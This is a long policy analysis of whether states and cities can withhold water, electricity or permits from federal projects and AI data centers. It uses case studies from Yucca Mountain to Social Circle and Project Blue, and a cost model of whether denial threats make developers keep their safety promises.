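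Congress has given some consent to state regulation of the electricity that federal agencies buy. A federal statute generally bars agencies from spending money on electricity in ways that conflict with state utility law, including the territories that states assign to utilities. A state could use that statute to make an agency follow the same tariff as other large customers. Reading the statute as permission for a special rule that left the agency without power would be much riskier.

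In 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centers. The companies that build there may still need state environmental permits, because being on federal land does not make them federal agencies. In *Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a private company mining in a national forest, though it suggested that the state could not use the permit to control basic land use there.

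### Is withholding water a refusal to help?

Suppose a federal agency plans a computing center and asks a city for 500,000 gallons of water a day. The city objects to the agency's work and refuses. It would argue that Illinois made the same choice about its county jails. The city owns the pipes and the treatment plant, and its employees run them. *Printz* forbids the federal government to draft those employees. The Court also refused to weigh the federal need against the burden on the sheriffs, so the city would say that the agency's need for the water is irrelevant.

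The agency would argue that a monopoly supplier's refusal works as a ban. When local police decline to help ICE, federal agents can still make the arrest, and when a county closes its jail, ICE can look for a private one. But a building may never open if the only water system refuses to serve it. Bibas looked at what New Jersey's law did in practice rather than whom it named, and a court taking the same approach could treat the city's refusal as control over a federal project.

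The city has the better constitutional argument if it acts only for itself. New Jersey had used its authority over a private company, and King County had used its leases to control what private companies did, but a city that declines to sell its own water regulates nobody. The agency would argue that refusing one federal customer is discrimination, because the city serves every factory and warehouse in town. The city could reply, citing *United States v. California*, that a right to withhold help includes the right to withhold it from the federal government in particular. But that case was about police helping to enforce federal law. A court might see selling water as ordinary business and hold that the city has no such right to refuse a customer for being federal. No court appears to have decided this for a data center.

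State law may settle the dispute first. In a state that follows Colorado's *Robinson* decision, a city that is the only supplier needs a utility-related reason to refuse service. A federal agency that sued on that basis would be asking a court to enforce state law, so the city could not use the anti-commandeering rule as a defense.

A city would therefore have a stronger case if it refused all customers above a certain size because its system lacked capacity, and if its officials, unlike Ypsilanti Township's, had not publicly objected to the agency's work.

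The monopoly is also weaker against a federal agency than against a private developer. With authorization from Congress, the federal government can condemn land, pipelines and water rights, even those a state or city owns, as long as it pays for them. A developer acting for itself can do this only if a legislature grants it the power.

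## When states and cities withheld water or services from federal projects

State and local officials have tried several times to stop federal projects by refusing to supply them. Nevada refused water to a nuclear waste site, Utah legislators tried to cut off a surveillance data center, and a small Georgia city locked the water meter at a planned immigration detention center. In the 1980s, many cities also refused contracts and sites to companies that made nuclear weapons. Only the Utah bills concerned a data center, but a city that refused water to a federal computing center would probably face many of the same arguments.

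### Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only site to study for burying the country's high-level nuclear waste. The Energy Department needed water to study the site and later to build and run the repository, so in 1997 it applied to Nevada for the permanent right to pump 430 acre-feet of groundwater a year, or about 140 million gallons. The State Engineer, Michael Turnipseed, denied the application in February 2000.

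Turnipseed ruled that the project "threatens to prove detrimental to the public interest", relying on a state law that made it illegal to store high-level nuclear waste in Nevada. He did not claim that water was short, and the Las Vegas Sun reported that even the opponents of the applications agreed there was enough groundwater.

The department sued in federal court, arguing that federal law preempted the refusal. The trial judge, Roger Hunt, at first left the matter to the state courts. In *United States v. Morros* (2001), Judge Nelson wrote for the Ninth Circuit that Hunt should have decided it himself, and the court sent the case back to him. The appeals court found only that the preemption claim was "not insubstantial" and did not rule that Nevada had to supply the water, as Hunt later pointed out in *United States of America v. State of Nevada* (2007).

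In 2003 Hunt told the state to reconsider without relying on its anti-waste law, which he thought amounted to a veto of the applications, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Yucca permit rejected again*. The State Engineer held a two-day hearing and refused the applications again, still citing the public interest. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects' *Legal Cases* lists an appeal in state court as pending, and no court appears to have decided whether the second refusal was lawful.

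Nevada had meanwhile let the department's temporary permits expire in April 2002, because the department had said that it had finished the studies they covered. In June the department asked Hunt to intervene. He declined because the site still had 114,850 gallons of drinking water in storage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water Spigots for Yucca Mountain Will Remain Closed, Judge Orders*. In December the two sides agreed on a limited supply for drinking, firefighting and maintenance, and Hunt made the agreement a court order.

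#### A broken agreement over water

That agreement led to the closest precedent in these episodes for denying a resource because its terms were broken. In 2003 the department told Nevada it wanted another 300,000 gallons of water to drill 8 to 10 holes for earthquake studies. Nevada did not agree. By early 2007 the plan had grown to 48 holes and 4 million gallons, and by May the project's acting director knew the true figure was more than 8 million gallons.

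The State Engineer ordered the department to stop using water for the new drilling. He then offered it 30 days to finish if it started no further work and let his inspectors in. The department called the conditions unacceptable, resumed drilling and apparently kept the inspectors out. It also asked Hunt to stop Nevada from interfering.

Hunt refused in August 2007. He found that the department had violated his order by using more water than it had agreed to, and wrote that the issues were "credibility and good faith", not preemption. He also saw no serious harm in a cutoff, because the department could truck water from a well for which it already had a permit. According to one of the department's internal documents, losing the permit applications would not affect current work.

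The ruling did not decide the main case, so it does not establish that a state may cut off a federal agency that breaks an agreement. It does suggest that a judge will be less receptive to a preemption argument from an agency that has ignored terms it signed. The breach was also easy to connect to the remedy, because the department had promised to limit its water use and then used too much. A skipped safety test would be harder to connect to a water cutoff.

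Nevada could not make the department stop, either. Hunt turned down the state's request to halt the drilling and urged both sides to negotiate, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Judge refuses to stop Yucca water use*. The department was pumping from wells at a site it controlled, so the state could not shut off the water itself.

#### What the refusal delayed

Water did not cause the main delays to the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository. The law required the Department of Energy to apply for a construction license within 90 days of the site's approval in July 2002, but the department did not apply until June 2008. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, after years of opposition from Nevada's senior senator, Harry Reid, who was by then Senate majority leader. Congress then stopped funding it.

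The refusal still counted against the project in 2015, when the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to recommend a construction license, partly because the department had never obtained the water rights it needed. The staff had found that the design met most of the safety requirements. The department had anticipated the water problem and in 2006 backed a bill declaring that its use of water did not harm the public interest, which would have removed Nevada's stated reason for refusing, but Congress did not pass it.

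### The Utah bills

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was also collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In the months that followed, the agency opened a large data center in Bluffdale, Utah, where the city supplies water to cool the computers. In 2014 Marc Roberts, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill that would have forbidden the state and its cities to help federal agencies collect data without a warrant. The bill would have required Bluffdale to stop supplying water to the data center. Roberts introduced a revised bill in 2015.

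Both bills drew on a model law called the Fourth Amendment Protection Act, which the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that urges states to resist federal power, promoted across the country. The model had four parts:

- State and local agencies, including public utilities, could not give material support to warrantless surveillance.
- State courts could not admit evidence that came from it.
- Public universities could not do research or recruiting for the NSA.
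- Companies that stepped in to replace the withdrawn services would face penalties.

The first three parts mostly tell a state's own institutions what to do, so they fit the anti-commandeering rule fairly well. The last is much more vulnerable because it would punish federal contractors for working for the federal government. Electricity posed a similar problem because a private company, Rocky Mountain Power, supplies the data center. Utah could refuse the NSA public water, but would have had to order the company to cut off its power.

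Bluffdale had its own reason to object, because it had borrowed about $3 million to build water lines to the site and was counting on the NSA's water bills to help repay the bond. If the state had ended the sales, residents could have been left with the debt. The 2015 version of the bill therefore let the city keep supplying water until it had paid off the bond. This was fairer to Bluffdale, but it meant that a cutoff that would have been immediate might not happen for years.

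Neither bill reached a vote in the full House. Legislators sent the first to a committee for further study, and some members sounded sympathetic at a hearing that November. The second stalled early in the 2015 session. Utah's leaders had welcomed the data center, which cost more than $1 billion, and a cutoff could have discouraged other federal projects and involved the state in a lawsuit. No court had to decide whether the bills were constitutional. California passed a version of the model law in 2014, but it applied only if the state actually knew that a federal request was illegal, and it did not cut off any facility.

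#### How much water was at stake

Before the data center opened, officials expected it to need as much as 1.7 million gallons of water a day. It later reportedly used about 23 million gallons a year, or roughly 63,000 a day, less than 4% of the forecast.

The lower figure makes a cutoff look much less threatening. A large tanker truck carries about 6,000 gallons, so the NSA could have replaced an average day's supply with 11 truckloads. Even on a summer day with six times the average demand, it would have needed about 63, which would have been expensive and inconvenient but possible on the NSA's budget. It could also have changed its cooling system while the city paid off the bond.

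The data center kept running. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015, but a national debate and a federal appeals court ruling explain that decision much better than Utah's two failed bills do.

### Social Circle

In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security paid $128.6 million for an empty warehouse in Social Circle, Georgia, a city of about 5,000 people roughly 50 miles east of Atlanta. Its agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to turn the warehouse into a detention center for up to 10,000 immigrants. City officials had learned of the plan from a newspaper. When an ICE representative asked how to open a water account, the city told her that it had locked the meter, according to GPB (2026).

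City manager Eric Taylor said the lock would stay until ICE explained how it would get water and sewer service without exceeding the city's limits. The city council later voted to support him. Councilman Tyson Jackson told GPB that the lock was "no political stunt" and that the city did not have enough water.

The figures support Jackson. Most of them come from a letter by Georgia's two Democratic senators, Office of Sen. Warnock's *Letter to Sec. Mullin and Director Lyons re Social Circle Facility* (2026), which cites DHS documents and the city's engineers:

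| | Permitted limit (gallons a day) | Spare capacity | Projected demand from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 1 million | About 200,000 at peak | More than 1.1 million |
| Sewage treatment | 650,000 | Up to 250,000 | About 1 million |

According to GPB, the city put the sewer limit slightly higher, at 660,000 gallons, and said the plant was already at capacity. The engineers estimated that the plant had 250,000 gallons to spare, but the detention center would have needed four times that much.

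DHS suggested trucking water in and waste out, or using neighboring counties' systems, though none of them served Social Circle. Trucking was far less realistic than it would have been in Utah because the center's drinking water alone would have required more than 180 tanker loads a day. The city estimated that building enough capacity would cost $44 million and take at least 28 months.

#### The lawsuit

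The federal government does not appear to have gone to court over the lock, but the city did sue. In May 2026 it asked a federal court to stop the project, claiming that DHS and ICE had skipped environmental reviews required by federal law and that the center would be a public nuisance under Georgia law, according to CBS News' *Social Circle sues ICE, DHS over proposed 10,000-bed immigration detention center*. In the complaint, the city warns of "dry taps and raw human waste spills", according to its law firm, Keker.

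The city sued to make the agencies follow federal law and cited its water shortage as evidence of harm. None of these claims depended on a right to refuse help to the federal government. Taylor said state officials had repeatedly told him they were powerless to stop the conversion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Social Circle sues Trump administration to stop warehouse conversion* (2026). But cities and states elsewhere were bringing similar environmental claims, and a case in Maryland had already led to a preliminary injunction.

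About a month after the suit, the city announced that DHS was dropping the plan, according to WABE's *DHS appears to axe plan to construct immigration detention megacenter* (2026). Law360's *ICE Says It Will Ditch Detention Site Fought By City* reports that the government asked the judge to pause the case because it no longer needed the facility. In October ICE formally proposed selling the warehouse, and by November it was on the market, according to CBS News' *Georgia warehouses purchased by ICE to turn into detention centers*.

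#### Did the lock work?

The lock probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because the administration was abandoning most of its warehouse program at the same time, including sites where no city had locked a meter. GAO's *Immigration Detention*, a federal audit from September 2026, found that ICE had bought 11 warehouses for about $1.07 billion without enough planning and intended to sell seven. ICE's unrecoverable spending on those seven exceeded $20 million.

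USA TODAY's *Trump’s $1B migrant warehouse plan crumbles* reports that the retreat followed a change of leadership at DHS, and that the government gave no reason for it, even in court. It found that DHS had pushed ahead in six states before settling basic questions about infrastructure and regulation. This led to lawsuits and local resistance, which helped delay or end plans for several sites. Social Circle also had an unusually useful ally in Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who supports strict immigration enforcement but accepted that the city lacked the water and sewers it would need.

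ICE still sought to expand detention. In July and August it spent $2.2 billion on four detention centers that the company CoreCivic already ran, according to CBS News' *ICE wasted millions of taxpayer dollars in rapid push*. The centers already had working water and sewer connections.

### Nuclear-free zones

During the 1980s, well over 100 American cities and counties declared themselves nuclear-free zones. Many declarations were symbolic. Others barred the local government from buying from or investing in companies that made nuclear weapons, and some tried to keep weapons work out of the area. Supporters objected to nuclear war on moral grounds and argued that weapons work made a city more dangerous. They did not claim that weapons makers used too much of anything the city supplied.

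Voters in Oakland, California, adopted one of the strictest versions in 1988. The ordinance banned work on nuclear weapons inside the city, restricted the movement of radioactive materials through it, and limited the city's contracts with weapons makers and its investments in them. It affected the federal government because the city contained an Energy Department office, an Army base, a Navy supply center and a major port.

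The Justice Department sued in 1989. In *United States v. City of Oakland* (1990), Judge John Vukasin struck down the ordinance, ruling that it interfered with federal control over national defense and atomic energy. Besides withholding the city's own help, the ordinance restricted what federal agencies, their contractors and shipping companies could do in Oakland.

Oakland adopted a narrower ordinance in 1992, which mainly restricts the city's own contracts and investments. Companies that want to do business with the city have had to disclose whether they work on nuclear weapons. Even this version is open to challenge under the *Gould* and *Crosby* decisions on government purchasing. But the federal government does not appear to have sued over it, perhaps because losing Oakland's business makes little difference to a weapons maker.

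Local nuclear-free laws usually passed where they would do little economic harm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was home to the Draper Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems. In 1983 about 60% of the city's voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons research, after defense companies paid for a large campaign against it. The laws' purchasing rules could also inconvenience the cities that passed them. In 2012 Takoma Park, Maryland, had to waive its nuclear-free law to use new library computers from a company with ties to the weapons program.

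The zones did not stop the government from buying or deploying nuclear weapons. The large cuts in the American arsenal that began around 1990 came from the end of the Cold War and agreements with Moscow.

### Capacity or principle

A shortage of capacity seems to be a safer reason for refusing service than an objection on principle. The long-standing capacity exception to a utility's duty to serve is stronger evidence for this than these episodes are. Social Circle's lock lasted as long as the city needed it, but no judge ever reviewed it. Nevada objected on principle, and its second refusal also survived.

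Nevada and Oakland both acted on principle, so their different results probably have more to do with the powers they used. Congress has long deferred to western states on water rights, as Hunt emphasized, and Nevada's statute expressly required the State Engineer to consider the public interest. Oakland had no comparable authority over nuclear weapons.

Citing a lack of capacity may not stop a project for good, because money can fix the shortage. If DHS had paid the $44 million and waited 28 months, Social Circle would have had little left to object to. More water would not have resolved Nevada's objection to nuclear waste. The capacity argument also works only if the project is too big for the system. The Georgia detention center would have needed several times the city's spare capacity, whereas the University of Michigan's computing center near Ypsilanti would use only a small share of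 the local sewer plant's.

None of the refusals changed federal policy by itself. Nevada's came closest, because the missing water rights became a formal obstacle to a license, but the project had already lost its funding. In Georgia, the federal government gave up one building and bought detention space elsewhere. The refusals seem to have mattered most when a project already faced other problems, such as poor planning, lawsuits or opposition from members of the president's own party.

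## Whether denial changes what a developer does

Even if a court upholds a denial, the developer may not change its behavior. It may be able to build in the next county, generate its own power or rent computers from someone else. If that costs less than keeping its promise, the threat of denial gives the developer little reason to keep it.

### When a threat works

A developer that cares only about money should keep its agreed terms if p × D is greater than C, where C is the cost of keeping them, D is the cost of a denial to the developer, and p is the chance that the state would impose the denial and the courts would uphold it.

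D is usually much smaller than the value of the site, because it is only the cost of the developer's cheapest alternative. If a company can replace a $10 billion campus by spending an extra $500 million, a threat to close the campus exposes it to a loss of only $500 million.

p can be lower than the legal arguments suggest, because officials may not want to carry out a threat that would cost them tax revenue. The builder of a 6,000 MW campus proposed for Cochise County, Arizona, expects it to bring in an extra $34 million to $103 million a year in taxes, according to KJZZ's *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (2026). A county that had come to rely on that money would find it hard to close the site over a skipped safety test.

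A developer can also avoid denial by complying late. The draft clause in Case B, for example, gives a developer 60 days to cure a breach of its safety framework. A developer could skip a test, run it only after receiving a notice, and lose almost nothing by waiting. The state could fix this by charging a penalty for each day since the breach began, even if the developer later cures it.

### An example: a 1,000 MW campus

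SpaceX says it will invest $50 billion in the Cochise County campus, including $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says*. That is about $8.3 billion per gigawatt, which almost certainly excludes most of the cost of the chips.

Suppose a company owns a 1,000 MW campus and trains its models there. The buildings and grid connection cost $8.3 billion and last 20 years, so they lose about $35 million in value each month. The computers cost $30 billion and last five years, so they lose $500 million a month. All the figures here and in the table are invented except the $8.3 billion, which comes from a source.

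| | Before construction | After construction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way out | Build in another state | Lease the campus to a rival and rent computers elsewhere |
| Land and plans lost | $50 million | None |
| Delay | 6 months | 9 months |
| Cost of each month's delay | $150 million in lost profit | $535 million in idle equipment |
| Total cost of denial | $950 million | About $4.8 billion |
| Chance that the denial happens and holds | 60% | 25% |
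| Expected cost | $570 million | About $1.2 billion |

A denial is more likely before construction because refusing a permit is legally much easier than revoking one. Once the campus is running, a denial would cost the developer about five times as much, but the expected cost only doubles because a denial is less likely by then.

If the promised safety test costs $100 million, including the cost of delaying the model's release, the threat of denial works in both cases. After construction, even a 3% chance of denial would be enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to have the same effect.

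If the developer has promised a six-month pause in training that would cost it $3 billion, the threat of denial fails both before and after construction. Before construction, it would fail even if denial were certain. After construction, it would work only if the chance of a denial that held were above 62%.

These results change if the developer rents the campus. The host then owns the idle equipment, and the contract determines whether the developer still has to pay for it. If the developer can stop paying, much of the loss falls on the host, which made no promise but would then have a strong reason to make the developer comply.

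### Another jurisdiction: Project Blue

Project Blue is a data center on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. Its builder, Beale Infrastructure, agreed in June 2025 to buy the land from Pima County and wanted Tucson to annex it so that the site could use city water, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025). The city council unanimously refused in August.

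The project stayed on the same land, under the county's jurisdiction. County supervisors had rezoned the land without binding terms on water, energy or community benefits, but in December they voted three to two for an agreement with such terms, according to KJZZ's *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules* (2026). That month Arizona's utility regulator also approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the site. The contract includes minimum payments and an exit fee, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *ACC greenlights energy agreement for TEP to power Project Blue data center* (2025). Lea Márquez Peterson, a commissioner who voted for it, cited the utility's "obligation to serve all customers within their territory" in the Arizona Corporation Commission's press release *ACC approves TEP energy supply agreement* (2025).

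Tucson's refusal changed the design of Project Blue. Beale had planned to cool the computers with reclaimed water but switched to air cooling, which it says will cut the site's water use to 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day. That water will come from two new wells, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. State permits allow the wells to pump more than four times that much. City officials had said that Tucson would have supplied treated wastewater in the long term, so the refusal moved the project to groundwater, though it will probably not use much.

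The city has kept up some pressure. In spring 2026 it discovered that a contractor had obtained a city water meter and was trucking water to the site to control dust, so it revoked the meter. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations, and Beale paused the work while the contractor looked for another source of water.

Project Blue was originally due to open in May 2027. Beale now says the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The refusal may have caused part of this delay, but the new cooling system, the negotiations with the county and Amazon's departure from the project may also have contributed.

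Refusals can spread, which makes it harder for the next developer to move a project to another jurisdiction. Pima County, Arizona, has paused new data centers while it considers limiting those on more than 25 acres to about 2.3% of its land. In Pinal County, the 3,000 MW La Osa campus has been rejected. But SpaceX now wants to build a campus twice that size in Cochise County, where planning commissioners are due to vote on December 9.

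A local pause can also come too late. In Utah, Box Elder County approved the enormous Stratos campus at a meeting that about 1,100 people attended, then adopted a six-month moratorium. The moratorium does not affect Stratos (Waging Nonviolence, *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*).

### On-site generation: xAI around Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI has used gas turbines to power its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, apparently because it wanted power sooner than the grid could deliver it. No government had cut off its electricity, but a developer that was denied grid power could use turbines too.

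At Colossus 1, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. For Colossus 2, it put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulators required no permit for them, treating them as mobile and temporary because they would stay on flatbed trailers.

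The NAACP's complaint says xAI installed at least 27 turbines, with a total capacity of 495 MW, in Southaven between August 1 and December 18, 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. At that pace, a company could replace the grid supply for a 1,000 MW campus in about nine months. Half the campus would be running after four and a half months, so the idle equipment in the example would cost about $2.4 billion instead of $4.8 billion, not counting turbines and gas. A state that withheld only electricity could therefore have much less leverage than one that suspended the whole site.

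Few companies could move that fast now. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years.

Turbines also create legal risks. In October 2026 Judge Debra Brown rejected requests to dismiss the NAACP's suit, first from the Justice Department and then from xAI. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan, so they did not qualify for the exemption. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to suspend the turbines' use during the case. xAI said in August that it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

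A state that wants to withhold power therefore also needs control over air permits for large generators. Even then, a company can easily put the generators in a state more willing to permit them, as xAI did for its Memphis site. Tennessee could at most have tried to block the line bringing in the power. The main challenge to xAI's turbines has come from private groups using a federal law that neither state can waive.

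Some states are making it easier for companies to bypass the grid. In *Derailing Data Centers Harms More than Just AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and Gardner (2026) praise a New Hampshire law that lets independent companies generate and sell electricity without state approval. They report similar steps in Utah, Oklahoma and West Virginia. Each such law makes a denial elsewhere less damaging to a developer willing to move to that state.

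### Federal land: Boulder City

Boulder City, Nevada, opposed a data center on city-owned land, and the builder, Townsite Solar 2, obtained permission to put one on federal land nearby. The company, which is owned by a Texas hedge fund, withdrew its proposal for the city's land after the planning commission recommended rejecting it in May 2026.

In June the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the federal agency that manages most public land in the West, let the company build a data center in place of a solar farm that BLM had approved in 2023. BLM relied on the old environmental review, reasoning that the two projects were "essentially like" each other. Townsite says it submitted plans for both sites in January 2025, according to KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight*, so it had prepared this alternative before the city turned against it.

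Along with control, the city lost the roughly $2.3 million a year it had expected from a lease and taxes. The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land* reports that the company's last known rent payment to BLM for the federal plot was $1,207.67 in 2023, when the permit covered only a solar farm.

Boulder City and environmental groups appealed to an Interior Department board, which suspended the approval in September. The board thought the challengers would probably win, and found that the environmental harm outweighed the "temporary financial harm to Townsite from the delay", according to KTNV's *Interior Department pauses BLM's plans for proposed Boulder City data center*. In October, according to a column in the Arizona Daily Star, BLM withdrew its approval so it could review the project again. In November, nearly 71% of Boulder City voters opposed allowing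 data centers on a large tract of city land.

Boulder City won because BLM had skipped a review, not because the city had a right to refuse the project. BLM can approve the data center again after a proper study. The city's refusal and the appeal have together delayed the company by months, and a developer that could move faster elsewhere might have given up.

Other companies are trying the same approach. BLM records show at least 17 data center campuses proposed on public land in six western states, according to CNA's *At least 17 data center campuses proposed on US public lands*. The federal government owns 80% of the land in Nevada but very little in eastern states, so developers there have far less federal land to turn to. Congress could remove this option by passing Representative Rashida Tlaib's No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act, which would ban large AI data centers on federal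 land.

Some state decisions still affect projects on federal land. Both candidates in Nevada's 2026 governor's race said data centers on public land would lose eligibility for state tax breaks if they broke state rules on energy costs and water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026).

### Existing computers and sites abroad

Renting an existing campus is the fastest way for a developer to get around a denial, if a suitable one is available. KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026) reports that xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own model, Grok, but has leased it to Anthropic to train Claude. No denial was involved, but the deal shows that even direct competitors will rent large clusters to each other.

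A state that denies one developer a new site may therefore only change which company uses which building. The developer could rent from a rival, and the rival could take over the new site. The developer would then pay extra rent and lose the time spent making the deal. The rent and delay could still be large when demand is strong, because a developer needs tens of thousands of chips in one place and a host has to move other customers to make room. A rule that applied to the developer wherever it rented would make this swap harder, but no state has one.

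A developer that builds abroad puts its computers outside an American state's authority. In a clip played in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind Stratos, says he also has 10,000 acres in Alberta, Canada. He does not say he chose Alberta because an American county had refused him, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a campus leaving the country for that reason. A developer would rarely need to leave, because there are so many other American counties to try. The federal government can also restrict exports of advanced chips, so a developer that goes abroad may face federal conditions in place of a state's.

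### How much opposition has stopped

Local opposition has stopped a lot of planned construction, although the counts use different definitions. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap, counts investments that companies canceled after sustained local opposition, and found at least $260 billion of them in the first nine months of 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch also includes projects that opposition only delayed, both in its *Q1 2026* and in its second-quarter count, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a figure for planned investments "halted" in the third quarter.

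| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Canceled after local opposition | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Canceled after local opposition | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed (at least 75 projects) | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed (45 projects) | $68 billion |
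| McLaren | July–September | Halted | About $64 billion |

Data Center Watch's first-half total of $198 billion is higher than Heatmap Pro's roughly $130 billion, as its broader definition would suggest. Heatmap Pro's third-quarter figure is twice McLaren's. Heatmap Pro thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The total also leaves out some projects stalled by the statewide pauses in New York and Texas.

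These totals probably overstate how much computing capacity the country has lost. Builders often propose several sites for one project, and many requests to connect to the grid never lead to a data center. AEP Ohio's queue fell by more than half once customers had to commit money. A project that one government blocks may still go ahead under another, as Project Blue did.

Companies would have spent the $260 billion on the canceled projects over several years, so it doesn't show that opposition stopped about a third of all investment, even though it equals about a third of the industry's expected spending for 2026, which the two articles put at $745 billion and more than $800 billion. Still, Heatmap Pro found that companies eventually canceled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026, which is too many to dismiss. None of the counts identifies a project that a government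 blocked because a developer broke a safety promise.

### How many states would have to act

A developer needs only one willing state with enough power, so denial would stop it from building only if nearly every state refused. Each state would also be tempted to accept the developer and collect the taxes. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wants to make his state a "Digital Delta" for data centers, according to Huddleston and Gardner.

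Suspending existing sites takes far fewer states. In *Powering Intelligence* (2024), the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute estimated that 15 states accounted for about 80% of the electricity that American data centers used in 2023. Virginia accounted for more than a fifth of the national total and Texas about a seventh. But these figures cover all kinds of data centers, and some of the largest AI campuses are in Indiana, Wisconsin, Louisiana and Tennessee.

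As few as two or three states acting together could be enough to constrain a single developer. Anthropic, for example, uses the New Carlisle campus in Indiana and leases Colossus 1 in Tennessee. If the states that hosted most of a developer's chips acted together, the developer could not easily move its work from one to another. But these states would be ones that had wanted data centers enough to attract them, so they may be the least willing to threaten one.

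#### Would a pact need Congress's consent?

The Constitution's Compact Clause bars states from making an "agreement or compact" with another state without Congress's consent. The Supreme Court has read the clause narrowly. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it said that states need consent only for agreements that could increase their political power at the expense of federal supremacy.

The Court applied that test in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). Several states had set up a commission, without Congress's approval, to help them audit companies that did business across state lines. The Court upheld the arrangement because it gave the states no power they lacked individually, and because each state could reject the commission's rules or withdraw at any time.

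*Northeast Bancorp v. Federal Reserve* (1985) suggests that it is even safer for states to pass similar laws separately. Massachusetts and Connecticut had passed similar laws that let banks from elsewhere in New England buy local ones. The Court doubted that this was a compact, because the states had created no joint body and each could repeal its law on its own.

Several states could therefore probably pass matching versions of Case B without Congress's consent, provided each decided for itself whether a breach had occurred. One state could accept another's findings as evidence. A joint commission that could order Indiana to suspend a campus over a breach that Tennessee had found would be much riskier, especially if Indiana could not withdraw. The federal government would argue that the states had jointly taken over national AI policy.

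Congressional consent would also help the states by making their compact federal law, if the compact covers a subject on which Congress could legislate (*Cuyler v. Adams*, 1981). Congress could also use its consent to authorize burdens on interstate commerce that would otherwise be unlawful. But consent normally needs the president's signature, and President Trump has opposed state regulation of AI.

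Matching state laws would still have to meet every other legal requirement. If Congress preempted a condition in one state, it would preempt the same condition in every state that had adopted it.

### Are data centers good leverage?

Astra Taylor, a writer and organizer, told Democracy Now! that "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control" over AI. She and Saul Levin argued in The Guardian for blocking data centers. On this view, ordinary people have little influence over a company's laboratories or Congress, but they can attend a county meeting and help stop a building the company needs. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, similarly describes a moratorium as "the only leverage we have".

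Good evidence shows that opposition can win terms on the use of local resources. Pima County approved Project Blue without binding conditions, but after months of protest the county obtained an agreement on water and cooling. In Texas, companies answered a state survey once their grid connections depended on it. Congress has also responded to voters' anger about electricity bills. Taylor's claim that the fight has changed the political conversation seems right.

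There is no comparable evidence yet that denial changes how developers test or train their models, and the protesters mostly haven't asked for that. A company can satisfy a county worried about water by changing its cooling system, and usually will, because the change is cheap compared with losing the site. A promise to pause training could cost far more.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support communities that weigh the costs of data centers but worry that the buildings distract from the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. The terms communities have won so far support that worry. For example, Beale's agreement with Pima County restricts how the data center is cooled but not what its eventual user may do with it.

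#### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause explicitly tied to AI safety. It would cover AI data centers above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, and facilities that develop or operate AI at scale. It would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

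Builders most often get around a local denial by moving to another county or state. That would not work under a national pause, and neither would generating their own power. Developers could still rent existing computers or build abroad.

The bill would give the public leverage over the industry, but not over any particular developer. Only Congress could end the pause, so a company could not end it by running its safety tests. A company could lobby for an AI law, and might do so sooner if it needed new data centers. It could also lobby for a weak law that met the bill's description, or for repeal of the pause. Companies that already owned large clusters might be in no hurry to end the pause, because it would keep competitors from catching up.

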